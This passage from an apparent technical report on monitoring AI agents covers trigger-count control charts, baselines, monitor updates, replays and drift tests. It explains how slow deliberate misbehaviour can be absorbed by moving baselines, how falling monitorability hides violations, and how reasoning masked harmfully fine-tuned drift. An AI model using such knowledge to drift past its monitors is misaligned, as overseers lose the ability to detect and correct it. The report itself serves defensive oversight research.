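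Dividing triggers by the number of tasks corrects for growth in workload. A company might also fit a trend to the trigger rate and treat its continuation as normal, but this is risky. If the rate began to climb during the baseline period because the agents were getting worse, the trend would include that climb, and the chart would not flag the decline as it continued. Thirty days are also too few to estimate a trend. With 50 triggers a day and no real change, the fitted slope has a standard error of 0.15 triggers per day, each day. Sixty days after the baseline period ends, an error of that size puts the forecast off by 11 triggers a day.

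### The risk-adjusted CUSUM

The expected count works when there are only a few types of task. If the chance of a trigger depends on many characteristics, each task needs its own baseline probability. Monitoring surgeons poses the same problem, because some patients are much more likely to die than others whoever operates. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, devised a CUSUM that adjusts for each patient's risk, after finding that an ordinary chart could make an experienced surgeon appear to perform poorly because of harder cases.

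Let *p* be the probability of a trigger for a particular task at the agents' normal behaviour. The odds of a trigger are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and *R* is the factor by which the chart should expect those odds to rise. After each task, the company adds a score to the sum, as in the Bernoulli CUSUM. In the notation of Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, the scores are

with a trigger: ln(*R* ÷ (1 − *p* + *R* × *p*))

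without a trigger: ln(1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *R* × *p*))

These are log-likelihood ratios. The formula uses odds because multiplying a high probability by *R* could give a value above 1. When the probability is small, it nearly equals the odds, so an *R* of 1.2 means the trigger rate rises by about 20%.

| Task | Baseline chance of a trigger | Score with a trigger | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edit | 0.25% | +0.1818 | −0.0005 |
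| Infrastructure work | 1.5% | +0.1793 | −0.0030 |

A trigger gets almost the same score on either type of task. Most of the adjustment comes from tasks without a trigger, since a harmless infrastructure task lowers the sum six times as much as a harmless edit. About 364 harmless edits offset a trigger on an edit, while about 60 harmless infrastructure tasks offset a trigger on infrastructure work. When infrastructure work grows to 30% of tasks and behaviour stays the same, the adjusted scores add up to about −1.1 a day on average. The unadjusted Bernoulli scores add up to +1.4 and soon cause a false alarm.

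In surgery, the scores for bad outcomes differ much more. Steiner and colleagues estimated that patients' risks of death ranged from 2.5% to 86%. With an *R* of 2, a death added 0.67 to the sum if the patient's risk was 2.5%, but only 0.26 if it was about 54%.

A simpler chart adds up observed minus expected outcomes. Steiner and colleagues compared it with the likelihood-score chart, running both as CUSUMs with an ARL0 of 9,600 patients. When the odds of death doubled, the likelihood-score chart raised an alarm after 215 patients on average, and the simpler one after 485. The simpler scores include no allowance, so their sum varies more by chance and needs a higher threshold. Moustakides's optimality theorem strictly applies only when every patient has the same risk, but Steiner and Woodall consider the likelihood scores probably close to optimal when risks differ.

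The method depends on accurate estimates of *p*. Surgeons can sometimes use a published risk model, but a company will usually have to build one from its own logs. Steiner and colleagues fitted theirs to 2,218 operations with logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome depend on known characteristics. To see how much errors in the model mattered, they drew 1,000 random samples of the same size from those operations, refitted the model to each and compared the resulting charts. A company could test its own model the same way.

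Such errors matter more when the mix changes. With thirty days of records, the expected count in the example has a standard error of 1.3 triggers a day at the usual mix. When infrastructure work grows to 30%, the standard error rises to 1.7, because more of the expected count depends on a single estimated rate. The effect is larger for types of task that used to be rare. If a type produced two triggers a day during the baseline period, its estimated rate has a standard error of 13%. If the company then receives ten times as many of these tasks, the standard error for that type alone is 2.6 triggers a day, about the size of a 5% rise in the total.

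### Task types without a history

A new type of task has no baseline rate. If 500 tasks of a new type replace older work each day, and the company assumes the average rate of 0.5%, it will expect them to produce 2.5 triggers a day. If the true rate is 1%, they will produce five. That raises the daily total by 5%, and after about six weeks the increase sets off the CUSUM tuned to a 10% rise.

Some methods can at least recognise this situation. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, trains one classifier to guess whether an observation is old or recent from the inputs alone, and a second to guess from the inputs and outcomes together. If the first classifier does well, the inputs have changed. If the second does clearly better than the first, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. But if the first is almost always right, the old and recent inputs barely overlap. The second then cannot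 do clearly better, whether or not that relation has changed, and the method classifies the two periods as incomparable.

Oda tested this method on 40 simulated streams of 20,000 observations. The method raised no false alarms, missed no changes and always identified the type of change correctly. Detectors that tracked only a model's errors also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. One of these was Page–Hinkley, which is closely related to the CUSUM. With a threshold high enough to prevent false alarms on unchanged streams, it still raised alarms in the family of streams where only the inputs changed. It also missed every change in one of the two families where the relation between inputs and outcomes changed.

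These results support adjusting for the task, but the method's delays of 500 to 1,650 observations would not apply to rare triggers. In the running example, 1,650 tasks produce about eight triggers, far too few to show that the agents' behaviour has changed by a fifth. The method would also treat a change in the monitor as a change in the relation between tasks and triggers.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach with conformal test martingales. It reweights past data to resemble the new inputs, so mild changes in the inputs don't raise an alarm. One example is a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The method should ignore a moderate increase in young adults, who are well represented in the training data, but raise an alarm if the patient population becomes much older than any in that data, or if a new microbe appears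 that is especially dangerous to children. A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, helps distinguish the last two cases. When Oda reimplemented the method, it detected strong changes within about 50 observations, much faster than the two classifiers, but missed three of five subtler ones.

For a new type of task, the company can exclude its triggers from the main chart and begin a separate baseline. At five triggers a day, the new baseline rate has a standard error of 8% after thirty days. Separating the triggers prevents a false alarm on the main chart, but if the agents handle the new work badly from the first day, the new baseline will include that bad behaviour. There is no earlier rate for comparison, so someone has to read a sample of the early transcripts.

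### Characteristics that the agent can influence

Adjusting for workload can also remove the drift that the chart is supposed to detect. Suppose that agents take eight actions per task and trigger the monitor on 0.0625% of actions, which gives 50 triggers a day. They then become less careful and need ten actions for the same tasks because they repeat failed steps. If each action is as likely as before to trigger the monitor, there are 62.5 triggers a day. A chart of triggers per task shows a rise of 25%, while a chart of triggers per action shows no change. The chart of triggers per action would have been the right one if the extra actions had come from users assigning longer tasks.

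Session length, the number of tool calls and the number of retries partly depend on how the agent behaves, so a safer risk model uses only what the company knows before the agent starts, such as who made the request, which repository it concerns and what permissions the agent has. If another language model assigns the task types, it should read the original request and not the finished transcript, where a botched edit may look like a difficult one. Agents can even influence the number of tasks if they can schedule work for themselves.

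Surgical risk scores have a similar weakness. Steiner and colleagues explain that the score they used left out lung disease and the technical difficulty of the coronary arteries because both depend on the surgeon's judgement. A surgeon who overstates them, knowingly or not, will always seem to do better than predicted.

They also recommend adding a new risk factor to the model if it explains why performance keeps differing from the prediction. This advice needs some caution with agents, because logs contain hundreds of variables, and after any alarm an engineer can probably find one that rose along with the triggers. The company should add a variable only if it was fixed before the agent began and also predicted triggers in the baseline period.

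Adjustment can't fully correct for users' reactions either. Users who lose confidence in an agent may still give it infrastructure work but keep the hardest jobs for themselves. The agent's tasks are then easier but still labelled as infrastructure, so the expected count is too high and hides some of the deterioration.

### Fixed and moving baselines

No risk model covers every change in the work, so a company may prefer to compare new data with a moving baseline, a window of recent observations that slides forward with the data. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in e-commerce data, uses both a moving baseline and a fixed one, which consists of data from before any drift.

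A fixed baseline can hide deterioration that follows an improvement. If the agents learn to avoid common mistakes and the count falls from 50 to 40, a later rise of 25% only brings it back to 50, and the chart shows nothing unusual. Steiner and colleagues therefore ran a second CUSUM to detect decreases and advised re-estimating the baseline when it signals. A moving baseline adjusts to improvements automatically, but it also adjusts to deterioration. Steiner and colleagues warned that an earlier surgical chart might never detect small, gradual changes because it kept updating its estimate of acceptable performance.

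In the running example, the daily mean rises by 0.25 triggers each day. Once the whole 30-day window lies on this ramp, the average of the previous 30 days equals the mean 15.5 days ago, so it stays 15.5 × 0.25, or about four triggers, below the current mean. After a year the agents produce 141 triggers a day, nearly three times as many as at the start, but the current mean is still only about four above the moving baseline.

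| Baseline | Gap on the ramp | How long a lasting step remains visible |
|---|---|---|
| Previous 30 days | 3.9 triggers | 30 days |
| Previous 90 days | 11.4 triggers | 90 days |
| 30 days, ending 60 days ago | 18.9 triggers | 90 days |
| Fixed | Grows by 0.25 a day | Indefinitely |

By Siegmund's formula, and ignoring noise in the baseline itself, a CUSUM tuned to a 10% rise would still detect a gap of four triggers in about three weeks. But if the ramp is only 0.05 triggers a day, the gap is 0.8 triggers and the average wait is more than five months, which is hard to distinguish from a one-year average wait for a false alarm (the ARL0). With a fixed baseline, the CUSUM would detect this ramp in less than ten weeks.

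With a moving baseline, a chart can also miss a small, sudden increase. After a lasting rise of 5%, the gap between the daily trigger count and the baseline is 2.5 triggers on the first day, which only equals the chart's allowance, and it shrinks each day after as the baseline adjusts. With a fixed baseline, the same chart detects the rise after 42 days on average.

A longer baseline window, or one that ends some time ago, preserves more of the gap, but it also responds more slowly to harmless changes in the work, so it causes false alarms for longer. The company faces a similar choice with the window of recent data that it compares with the baseline. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that large windows may miss rapid changes, while small ones may miss gradual changes. In either case, the limits must allow for repeated testing. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of drift in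 automatic evaluation, applied an ordinary 5% significance test to a rolling window after every observation, and this raised false alarms on 67% and 75% of the unchanged streams from its two datasets.

### A simulation with agents that learn

Agents that store new information can change in ways their owners want. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five such agents, each with a language model and its own memory. Of the 50 questions the agents had to answer, 40 had permanent answers and ten had answers that changed from time to time. At each step, every agent asked another agent five questions and could store the replies. When the agents did not update their memories, their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%. Updating kept it much higher, so a well-behaved agent in this environment had to keep changing its answers.

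The researchers converted the agents' answers into numerical vectors, measured how much the whole group differed from one step to another, and reduced the result to a single number per step, which they plotted on a Shewhart chart. When they estimated the limits from steps 100 to 300 and held them fixed, the number gradually moved away from its old mean and triggered repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. When they instead re-estimated the limits from the previous 200 steps, the number stayed mostly within them.

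They also proved a lemma about a drawback of this moving baseline. If the charted value jumps permanently by a fixed amount, the window gradually fills with values from after the jump, and the detectable part of the shift is proportional to the share of old values left in the window. Once only new values remain, the chance of an alarm is the same as if the jump had never happened. This is because the chart measures how far the latest value lies from the window's mean, in units of the window's standard deviation, and adding the same amount to every value does not change that distance.

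Helm and colleagues note that a CUSUM with a moving reference is also subject to this effect. It can accumulate evidence while the shift is entering the window, but the reference soon adapts to the new values and the sum stops growing. A CUSUM with a fixed reference keeps that evidence, along with any evidence from harmless learning. Helm and colleagues also show that a moving baseline can absorb deliberate misbehaviour if it grows slowly enough.

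The experiment charts a summary of the agents' answers rather than their triggers, and this summary can change a great deal while the trigger rate stays the same. The researchers calculated the summary from all the time points together, so its value at each step partly depended on later steps, which a live monitor could not know. The lemma assumes that values are independent and have a constant distribution before the shift, and the researchers acknowledge that their simulated data violate this assumption. It also requires the shift to change only the mean, whereas trigger counts become more variable as their mean rises. But the ramp example shows that the basic mechanism needs none of these assumptions, because a baseline made only of recent data contains no record of how the agents behaved before.

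### Whether any monitor can avoid the dilemma

Helm and colleagues conclude that fixed baselines raise alarms about legitimate learning and that moving baselines miss slow harmful change. They conjecture, but have not proved, that under suitable but unspecified conditions no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate change and detect every adversary.

The conjecture is almost certainly right for a monitor that has only the total trigger count, because a change in the work and a change in behaviour can produce identical counts. It is less convincing for monitors with more information. Helm and colleagues expect the dilemma to remain even for monitors with access to an agent's reasoning, tool calls and memory, but they call this an open question.

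Task labels can help distinguish a change in workload from a change in behaviour. A shift from edits to infrastructure work alters the number of tasks of each type, while a change in behaviour alters the trigger rate within a type. Experiments by Oda and by Prinster and colleagues show that this works when the recorded inputs capture the relevant differences, but they can't show that a company's labels will capture them. Fixed tests, such as the repeated anchor items in *Who Drifted*, offer another comparison because the tasks stay the same.

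Neither kind of information shows whether a change in behaviour is acceptable. An agent that starts to offer unrequested refunds and an agent that learns a new refund policy may both behave differently on exactly the same task. Which changes are acceptable depends on what the company wants, so someone has to read the transcripts and decide. This is a stronger argument against updating baselines automatically than against updating them at all. Xie suggests that when a detector signals a new regime, the old guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt. A company could treat baselines the same way, keeping each one fixed until an alarm or a known event, such as a new model, and replacing it only after a review.

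It should also keep the old baselines. Suppose the adjusted count rises by 0.1 triggers a day and the company approves a new thirty-day baseline every month. Each baseline is only three triggers higher than the last, and the difference between two baselines has a standard error of nearly two, so a reviewer could easily attribute the rise to chance. After six months the total rise is 18 triggers, or about nine standard errors. No single review would have found it, but comparing the latest baseline with the first does, provided the monitor still flags the same conduct as it did six months earlier.

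## Changes in the monitor and repeated measurement of the same behaviour

Few monitors stay the same for six months. A company may change the monitor's model, its prompt or the score at which it raises a trigger. It may also rewrite the policy, start checking actions that the monitor used to skip, or regularly retrain the monitor on reviewers' decisions. Any of these changes can alter the trigger rate when the agents' behaviour has not changed, or keep the rate steady while their behaviour gets worse.

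### What an update does to a monitor

In two studies, newer models were not consistently stricter than the versions they replaced, so a company cannot assume that updating its monitor will produce more triggers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma model looked stricter on a small, specially constructed set, but on the larger pool the difference could have been chance. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) also found no consistent direction of change across five updates of models that grade essays. Two successive updates of Claude Sonnet shifted its severity in opposite directions, and the second shift was about three times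 as large as the first.

The kind of shift in a monitor's scores matters more than its direction. If all scores move up or down together, the effect is the same as moving the threshold, so sensitivity and the false-positive rate rise or fall together. If the scores change order, the monitor flags different tasks, even when the number of triggers stays the same. If the scores stop varying, as Mistral's did, the monitor flags nearly everything or nearly nothing. Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating only when all scores shift together. Although the new Mistral model's final scores no longer varied, it could still list the proposals' defects, and it found more of them in flawed proposals than in good ones, which its predecessor had failed to do.

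Rewriting a policy changes what counts as a violation, so the violation rate can change even if the agents behave as before and the monitor is just as accurate. Wider coverage adds triggers from actions that nobody checked before. If the company records which check raised each trigger, it can easily account for these additions by continuing the old chart with only the old checks.

The effect of retraining on reviewers' decisions is harder to see because each change is small. When reviewers keep dismissing one kind of flag, the retrained monitor gradually stops raising it. False triggers then fall a little every week, and the chart looks the same as if the agents were slowly improving.

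Some updates are missing from the company's records because the provider of the monitor's model makes them. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) repeated identical prediction tasks on GPT models for 18 months, and a change at the provider's end shifted one model's error sharply within a day. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) gave Grok 4 the same prompt about a pseudo-scientific claim in two sessions, two weeks apart. On the website, its scores ranged from 10 to 92 in the first session and from 70 to 75 in the second. Through the programming interface, its average score was about 25 in both sessions. A company therefore has to test its monitor through the same route it uses in production.

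### Why the trigger rate cannot identify the cause

In the example of 10,000 tasks and 50 triggers a day, many combinations of violations and monitor errors could produce the same total. Suppose this time that the monitor catches 80% of violations and that agents violate the policy in 0.2% of tasks.

| | Violation rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Triggers a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2% | 80% | 0.34% | 16 true + 34 false = 50 |
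| More violations, fewer false positives | 0.325% | 80% | 0.24% | 26 true + 24 false = 50 |
| More violations, lower sensitivity | 0.325% | 49% | 0.34% | 16 true + 34 false = 50 |

Violations rise by more than 60% in the second and third rows, but the trigger rate stays at 0.5%. A longer record would not help distinguish the three cases, because the daily counts follow practically the same distribution in all of them. Any chart that uses only those counts must therefore behave the same way in all three, whatever its threshold. The trigger rate is a single number that depends on three unknowns. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes a closely related problem, which it calls evaluator-replacement ambiguity. When a score changes after someone has replaced the judge, the reason cannot be determined from the score alone.

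A change in the monitor that only partly cancels a change in the agents' behaviour can still delay an alarm by weeks, and ordinary management can make the two cancel exactly. If reviewers can handle 50 triggers a day and the company keeps adjusting the monitor's threshold to produce that many, the chart of daily triggers will stay flat however the agents behave.

### Correcting for the monitor's errors

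If the company knows the monitor's error rates, it can estimate the violation rate with the Rogan–Gladen correction introduced earlier, which is (trigger rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate). The basic condition, stated in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), is that the monitor must flag violations at a higher rate than acceptable work. In the first row of the table, the result is 0.16 ÷ 79.66, or 0.2%. The numerator is so small that an error in the false-positive rate, which carries into it almost in full, can substantially change the result.

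| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated violation rate |
|---|---|
| 0.24% | 0.33% |
| 0.34% | 0.20% |
| 0.44% | 0.08% |
| 0.54% | −0.05% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate moves the estimate by about 0.125 points, as much as the whole rise in violations in the example. Sensitivity matters much less, since the estimate would be 0.23% if sensitivity were 70% instead of 80%. The company would need about 13,000 acceptable tasks with human labels to measure a false-positive rate of 0.34% to within 0.1 points with 95% confidence, and it would need them again for every new version of the monitor.

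Negative estimates also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a language model that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, an error rate was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Having reviewers read a week of triggers takes 700 readings instead of many thousands. They would find 16 true triggers a day in the first row of the earlier table and 26 in the second, or 112 against 182 over the week, a difference of about four standard errors. These counts do not depend on the monitor's false-positive rate. This method cannot detect the change in the third row, where the number of true triggers stays at 16 because the monitor misses the additional violations. Reviewers' standards can also drift, so the company should mix in some triggers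 from months ago without marking them.

### Replaying stored transcripts

A more direct way to measure the effect of a monitor update is to run the new monitor on transcripts that the old one has already checked. The agents' behaviour and the workload are then identical, so any systematic difference in the results comes from the monitor.

Suppose the new version drops 15 of a typical day's 50 triggers and adds five others. When both versions are run on the same week of stored transcripts, the total falls from 350 to 280. The standard error of that difference is about 12, because tasks that get the same verdict from both versions add nothing to it. Comparing a live week before the update with one after it would give a standard error of about 25, and the difference would also include any change in the agents' behaviour.

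The result also provides a new baseline of 40 triggers a day, which is what the new version would produce if behaviour and workload had stayed the same. If the live count is still 50, the agents or their work must have changed, as in the second row of the table. The old chart would not show this change because the count is still 50, but a CUSUM with the new baseline, tuned to this 25% rise and with an ARL0 of 365 days, would detect it after about four days on average.

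Replaying the whole thirty-day baseline period takes 300,000 runs of the monitor and gives a mean of 40 with a standard error of 1.2, so the company doesn't have to wait another month for a baseline. If the company replays all the old triggers but only a tenth of the other tasks, and counts each new trigger from that tenth ten times, it needs about 31,000 runs and the standard error rises only to 1.7.

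The replay needs to include tasks that the monitor did not flag, because replaying only the old triggers can make an unchanged monitor look more lenient. Suppose that 20 of each day's 50 triggers are borderline cases that the monitor would flag only half the time. On a second run, the unchanged monitor would flag about 40 of the same 50 tasks, the same result as the more lenient version in the example. In live use, the monitor also flags about ten other borderline tasks, which keeps the total near 50, but a replay of old triggers leaves those tasks out.

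The company should therefore run the old version a second time. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran a judge that compared the answers of two language models, with nothing changed, and 21.2% of the outcomes on single prompts differed. The overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points, while changing the judge moved it by up to four. The two models were almost equally good, so close calls were probably more common than in most monitoring.

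### Why old transcripts may not represent new behaviour

A replay measures the monitor's errors on the agents' old work, but its errors on new work can differ. Zhang and Yang found that the Mistral update that made the model's scores useless on research proposals did not stop it from telling good code from bad. A new monitor might likewise do well on last month's file edits but badly on a kind of task users began assigning this week.

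New agents may also break the policy in new ways. If an old agent deleted files without permission and its successor instead writes a script that deletes them later, the stored transcripts contain no example of the script. Replaying them would accurately measure the monitor's sensitivity to direct deletion, which no longer happens, but not its sensitivity to the script.

Comparing monitors on stored transcripts is harder if the monitor blocks actions. After a block, the agent tries something else, and the transcript includes those retries. If the new monitor had allowed the first action, the retries would never have happened. Only the verdicts up to the first disagreement in each session can therefore be compared fairly.

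### Running two versions together and recording the dates

Running both versions of the monitor on live work for a few weeks addresses the first two problems, because both evaluate current tasks and current behaviour. The old chart can continue without a break while the company collects a baseline for the new one, but the cost of monitoring doubles for that period. If the monitor blocks actions, only one version can be in control, and the other evaluates sessions that the first has already influenced.

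Running both versions of the monitor in parallel shows how they differ, but not which is right. It also does not reveal violations that both miss.

A version log is the easiest precaution. It should record the monitor's model, prompt, threshold, policy and coverage, and the same details for the agent. Each entry marks a date on which the trigger rate may jump, so the company can restart its chart there with a baseline from the replay. If the company updates the agent and the monitor on the same day, it can't use the log to separate their effects. If the updates are two weeks apart, a jump from 50 to 60 triggers a day is about 3.6 standard errors in a comparison of the two weeks before and after an update. The log won't include a provider's unannounced changes, and to detect those the company needs a test that it repeats continually.

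### Fixed items with human labels

*Who Drifted* describes such a test. Before monitoring begins, people label a fixed set of items, called anchors. The current judge then scores an anchor at regular intervals, and a betting detector of the kind described earlier tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. A change in the product cannot affect this gap, because the anchors and their labels stay the same. A second detector tracks the judge's scores on new items. If it raises an alarm, the company waits for a set number of further items before blaming the product, so that the first detector has time to detect a change in the judge.

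In one experiment, the strong judge received a stricter prompt, which lowered its scores on most criteria. With 200 anchors, one after every fifth item, and a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and to the product in the other ten. In half of the runs, the product had also become worse. When both detectors raise an alarm close together, however, the method reports only the change in the judge, so the company has to investigate the product again afterwards.

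The method's accuracy depends heavily on the number of anchors. In another experiment, the judge's scores fell by a quarter of the scale. With 50 anchors, one after every twentieth item, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. The faulty scores had triggered the main detector long before the few anchors showed that the judge had changed. A sensitive chart of live behaviour therefore needs a test of its monitor that detects changes just as quickly.

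Smaller changes take longer to detect. When a newer Gemini model replaced the judge and gave slightly higher scores, the larger anchor set detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. A Page–Hinkley detector, calibrated to give few false alarms, detected it in only 8% of runs on the first dataset. In these runs the change was never mistaken for a change in the product, partly because the main detector checked only for falling scores and the new judge raised them.

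For rare triggers, a random set of anchors would be almost useless, because only one in 200 ordinary tasks would trigger the monitor on average. The company would have to include many violations and borderline cases, but a shift measured on such a set would differ in size from the shift in live traffic. Zhang and Yang found that anchors can overstate or understate a shift. The Gemma update appeared nearly three times as large on their constructed anchors as on the wider pool, while an update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 changed accept-or-reject decisions for 12.5% of the anchors but 33% of the pool. Their proposed audit of about 200 judge calls can give a quick warning before an update, and a replay of ordinary traffic can then measure the effect.

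Anchors also become outdated if the company rewrites its policy, because the old human labels no longer represent what it wants. People then have to label the set again.

### Giving the agent the same tasks again

Replays and anchors test the monitor. The company can test the agent by giving it the same set of tasks every week, so that changes in workload don't affect the results. If the company keeps the old monitor to judge those results, the three measurements together can separate the three causes.

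| What has changed | Live trigger rate | Current monitor on stored transcripts | Agent's new attempts at fixed tasks, judged by the old monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Monitor | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Workload mix | Changes | Same | Same |

The table assumes that each change is large enough to measure and affects the tasks in question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) examined how large a change has to be to be measured. The study used two small chat models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which cannot. Thirty questions tested whether a model would decline more resources or access than its task required, and another 30 tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question had six wordings. Another 35 prompts contained clearly harmful requests.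 A separate language model classified every reply.

Kaplan first measured how much the results varied when nothing had changed. In this null test, each of 40 model versions answered the questions about resources twice. The two samples typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan then created known amounts of drift by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Kaplan always compared the results with a model trained only on correct answers, because fine-tuning can change behaviour even when the data are harmless. Fine-tuning Llama on correct medical advice alone reduced its refusals of harmful requests by 19 points.

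### Judge noise, model noise and the smallest detectable shift

Kaplan also had the classifier judge the same 600 replies again, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. On the resource questions, the classifier's inconsistency accounted for only 2–16% of the variability in comparisons, while the models' own randomness accounted for 73–96%. More questions would therefore improve precision far more than a better classifier would.

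That conclusion doesn't apply to the live trigger rate, where false triggers cause most of the random variation. A consistent classifier can also be inaccurate, since it can repeat the same mistake every time.

The smallest shift that the test would detect 80% of the time was about three points for Qwen with reasoning on. On the same questions, it was 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning, because their answers varied more. For the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions.

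The rise in the running example, from 0.2% to 0.325% of tasks, is far smaller. Detecting it would take about 26,000 independent tasks for each version of the agent, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. A practical test needs tasks that tempt the agent to break the policy. If the agent breaks it in 20% of those tasks, about 290 independent runs per version are enough to detect a rise to 30%. Such a test can show that the agent has become more prone to breaking the policy, but not how often it does so in ordinary work.

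Repeating one task many times adds limited information. Kaplan found that similarity between wordings of the same question could triple the variance of a comparison. Results for the same model also differed by up to three points between servers, so the two versions being compared should run on the same server.

A combined score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run with seven types of behaviour, harmful training lowered the overall score by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, although the score for declining extra resources fell by about 18 points.

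### Drift that reasoning hides

Switching off Qwen's reasoning produced the most surprising result. The figures are percentage-point changes in the share of acceptable answers to the questions about resources, compared with the model trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
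| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but differed from it by 30 points when reasoning was off. Measurements of the model's internal activity also shifted steadily as the harmful share increased, so the training had changed the model even where its answers looked normal.

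A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment at 75% harmful answers, the shift was 21 points without reasoning and five points after 256 tokens of reasoning, even though that limit usually cut the reasoning off before it finished. Meaningless filler of the same length seemed to hide some of the shift too, but that result was uncertain. Kaplan also checked whether the model reasoned towards a bad answer and then concealed it, and found this in fewer than 2% of replies.

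A fixed test of a deployed agent covers only the settings used in the test. Developers sometimes change those settings, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning in March 2026. If a model had already drifted in the way Kaplan's did, the number of triggers could rise sharply on the day of such a change, and investigators would blame the new setting for a fault that earlier training had caused. Running the fixed tasks both with and without reasoning would reveal the fault sooner. The evidence comes from two small models given deliberately harmful training, and nobody yet knows whether reasoning hides drift equally well in larger models.

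### Does a constant bias cancel?

Kaplan argues that a drift test doesn't need an especially capable judge. If the judge makes the same errors before and after a change, those errors cancel out in the comparison, unless the judge can't detect any part of the change.

By the trigger-rate identity, a constant false-positive rate cancels out when measuring change, but missed violations make every change look smaller. For example, Kaplan's classifier for medical answers recognised 77% of answers known to be harmful and wrongly flagged none of the correct ones. It labelled as harmful 54% of the answers that the most harmfully trained Qwen model gave with reasoning off. If the 77% applies to those answers too, the true share was about 70%, and the measured rise was in the right direction but nearly a quarter too small.

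It is harder to tell whether the judge's errors stay constant when the agent changes. Kaplan offers the null test as direct evidence that they cancel, but both samples in that test come from the same model. Any fixed judge would find no difference between them on average, even one that classified replies by their length. The test therefore measures noise and cannot show how the judge treats a model that has changed.

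*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) provides evidence that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between the models it grades. When one judge graded two models' answers to the same kind of biology questions, its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate was 0.53 for one model and 0.18 for the other. If a monitor had those values for two versions of an agent, the same increase in violations would produce about three times as many additional triggers for one version as for the other. On mathematics questions, the same judge's values were 0.67 and 0.64, with no clear difference between the models.

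Fiedler also tried to correct both models' results with a single set of error rates. In the worse of the two subjects, one such comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A poor judge is especially risky here because any mismatch in the error rates is divided by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, so the resulting error grows as that difference shrinks. The two models came from different developers and probably differed more than successive versions of one agent would. But companies do switch their agents to models from other developers, which is when they most want to compare behaviour before and after.

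The company therefore needs to check whether the monitor's bias has stayed constant each time the agent changes. It can have people label a sample of work from each of the old and new agents, with enough violations in both samples, and compare the monitor's error rates. Fiedler warns that finding no significant difference is necessary but not sufficient to show that the bias is constant, because a small sample may fail to reveal a difference.

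### Agents that become harder to monitor

Sensitivity can also fall gradually without an update to the monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes monitorability as a property of both the monitor and the agent, since some agents' reasoning may be harder to understand than others'. In December 2026, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which tracks the properties that make agents monitorable in the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. Many of those properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

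The third row of the identification table shows how this could hide a rise in violations. Violations rise from 20 to 32.5 a day, but the monitor now catches only 49% of them, so the number of true triggers stays at 16. A replay would show no change, because the monitor is the same and the old transcripts are as easy to judge as before. Anchors have the same weakness. Reviewers who read the triggers would also miss the rise, because they would still find 16 true ones a day.

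The missing evidence is in the tasks that the monitor did not flag. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that when a monitor flags nothing, this puts no limit on the true rate of violations without independent human labels. But random samples of unflagged tasks must be large when violations are rare. Missed violations increase from four to about 16 a day, out of some 9,950 unflagged tasks, and people would have to read about 10,000 unflagged tasks in each period to detect that increase reliably.

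Fixed tasks are more efficient if a program can check the outcome without using the monitor, for example by testing whether the agent changed a file it had no permission to touch. Suppose the monitor flags 80 of 100 violations in such tasks one month and 49 of 100 in a later set. The difference is nearly five standard errors, so the company knows that the monitor's sensitivity has fallen. However, the violations in these tasks must resemble real ones, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Kaplan's questions were easy to recognise as a test, with two judges rating them six out of seven, on average, for how likely they were to come from one.

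## Experiments on language models with known changes

A researcher who introduces a change on purpose knows when it began, so they can count the false alarms before it and measure how long detection takes after it. The simulations described earlier do this with random numbers. The experiments below use text, images and recorded answers from real systems, or simulated agents. None tests weeks of minor triggers, but several measure problems a company would face when charting triggers.

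### How a detector can learn what to look for

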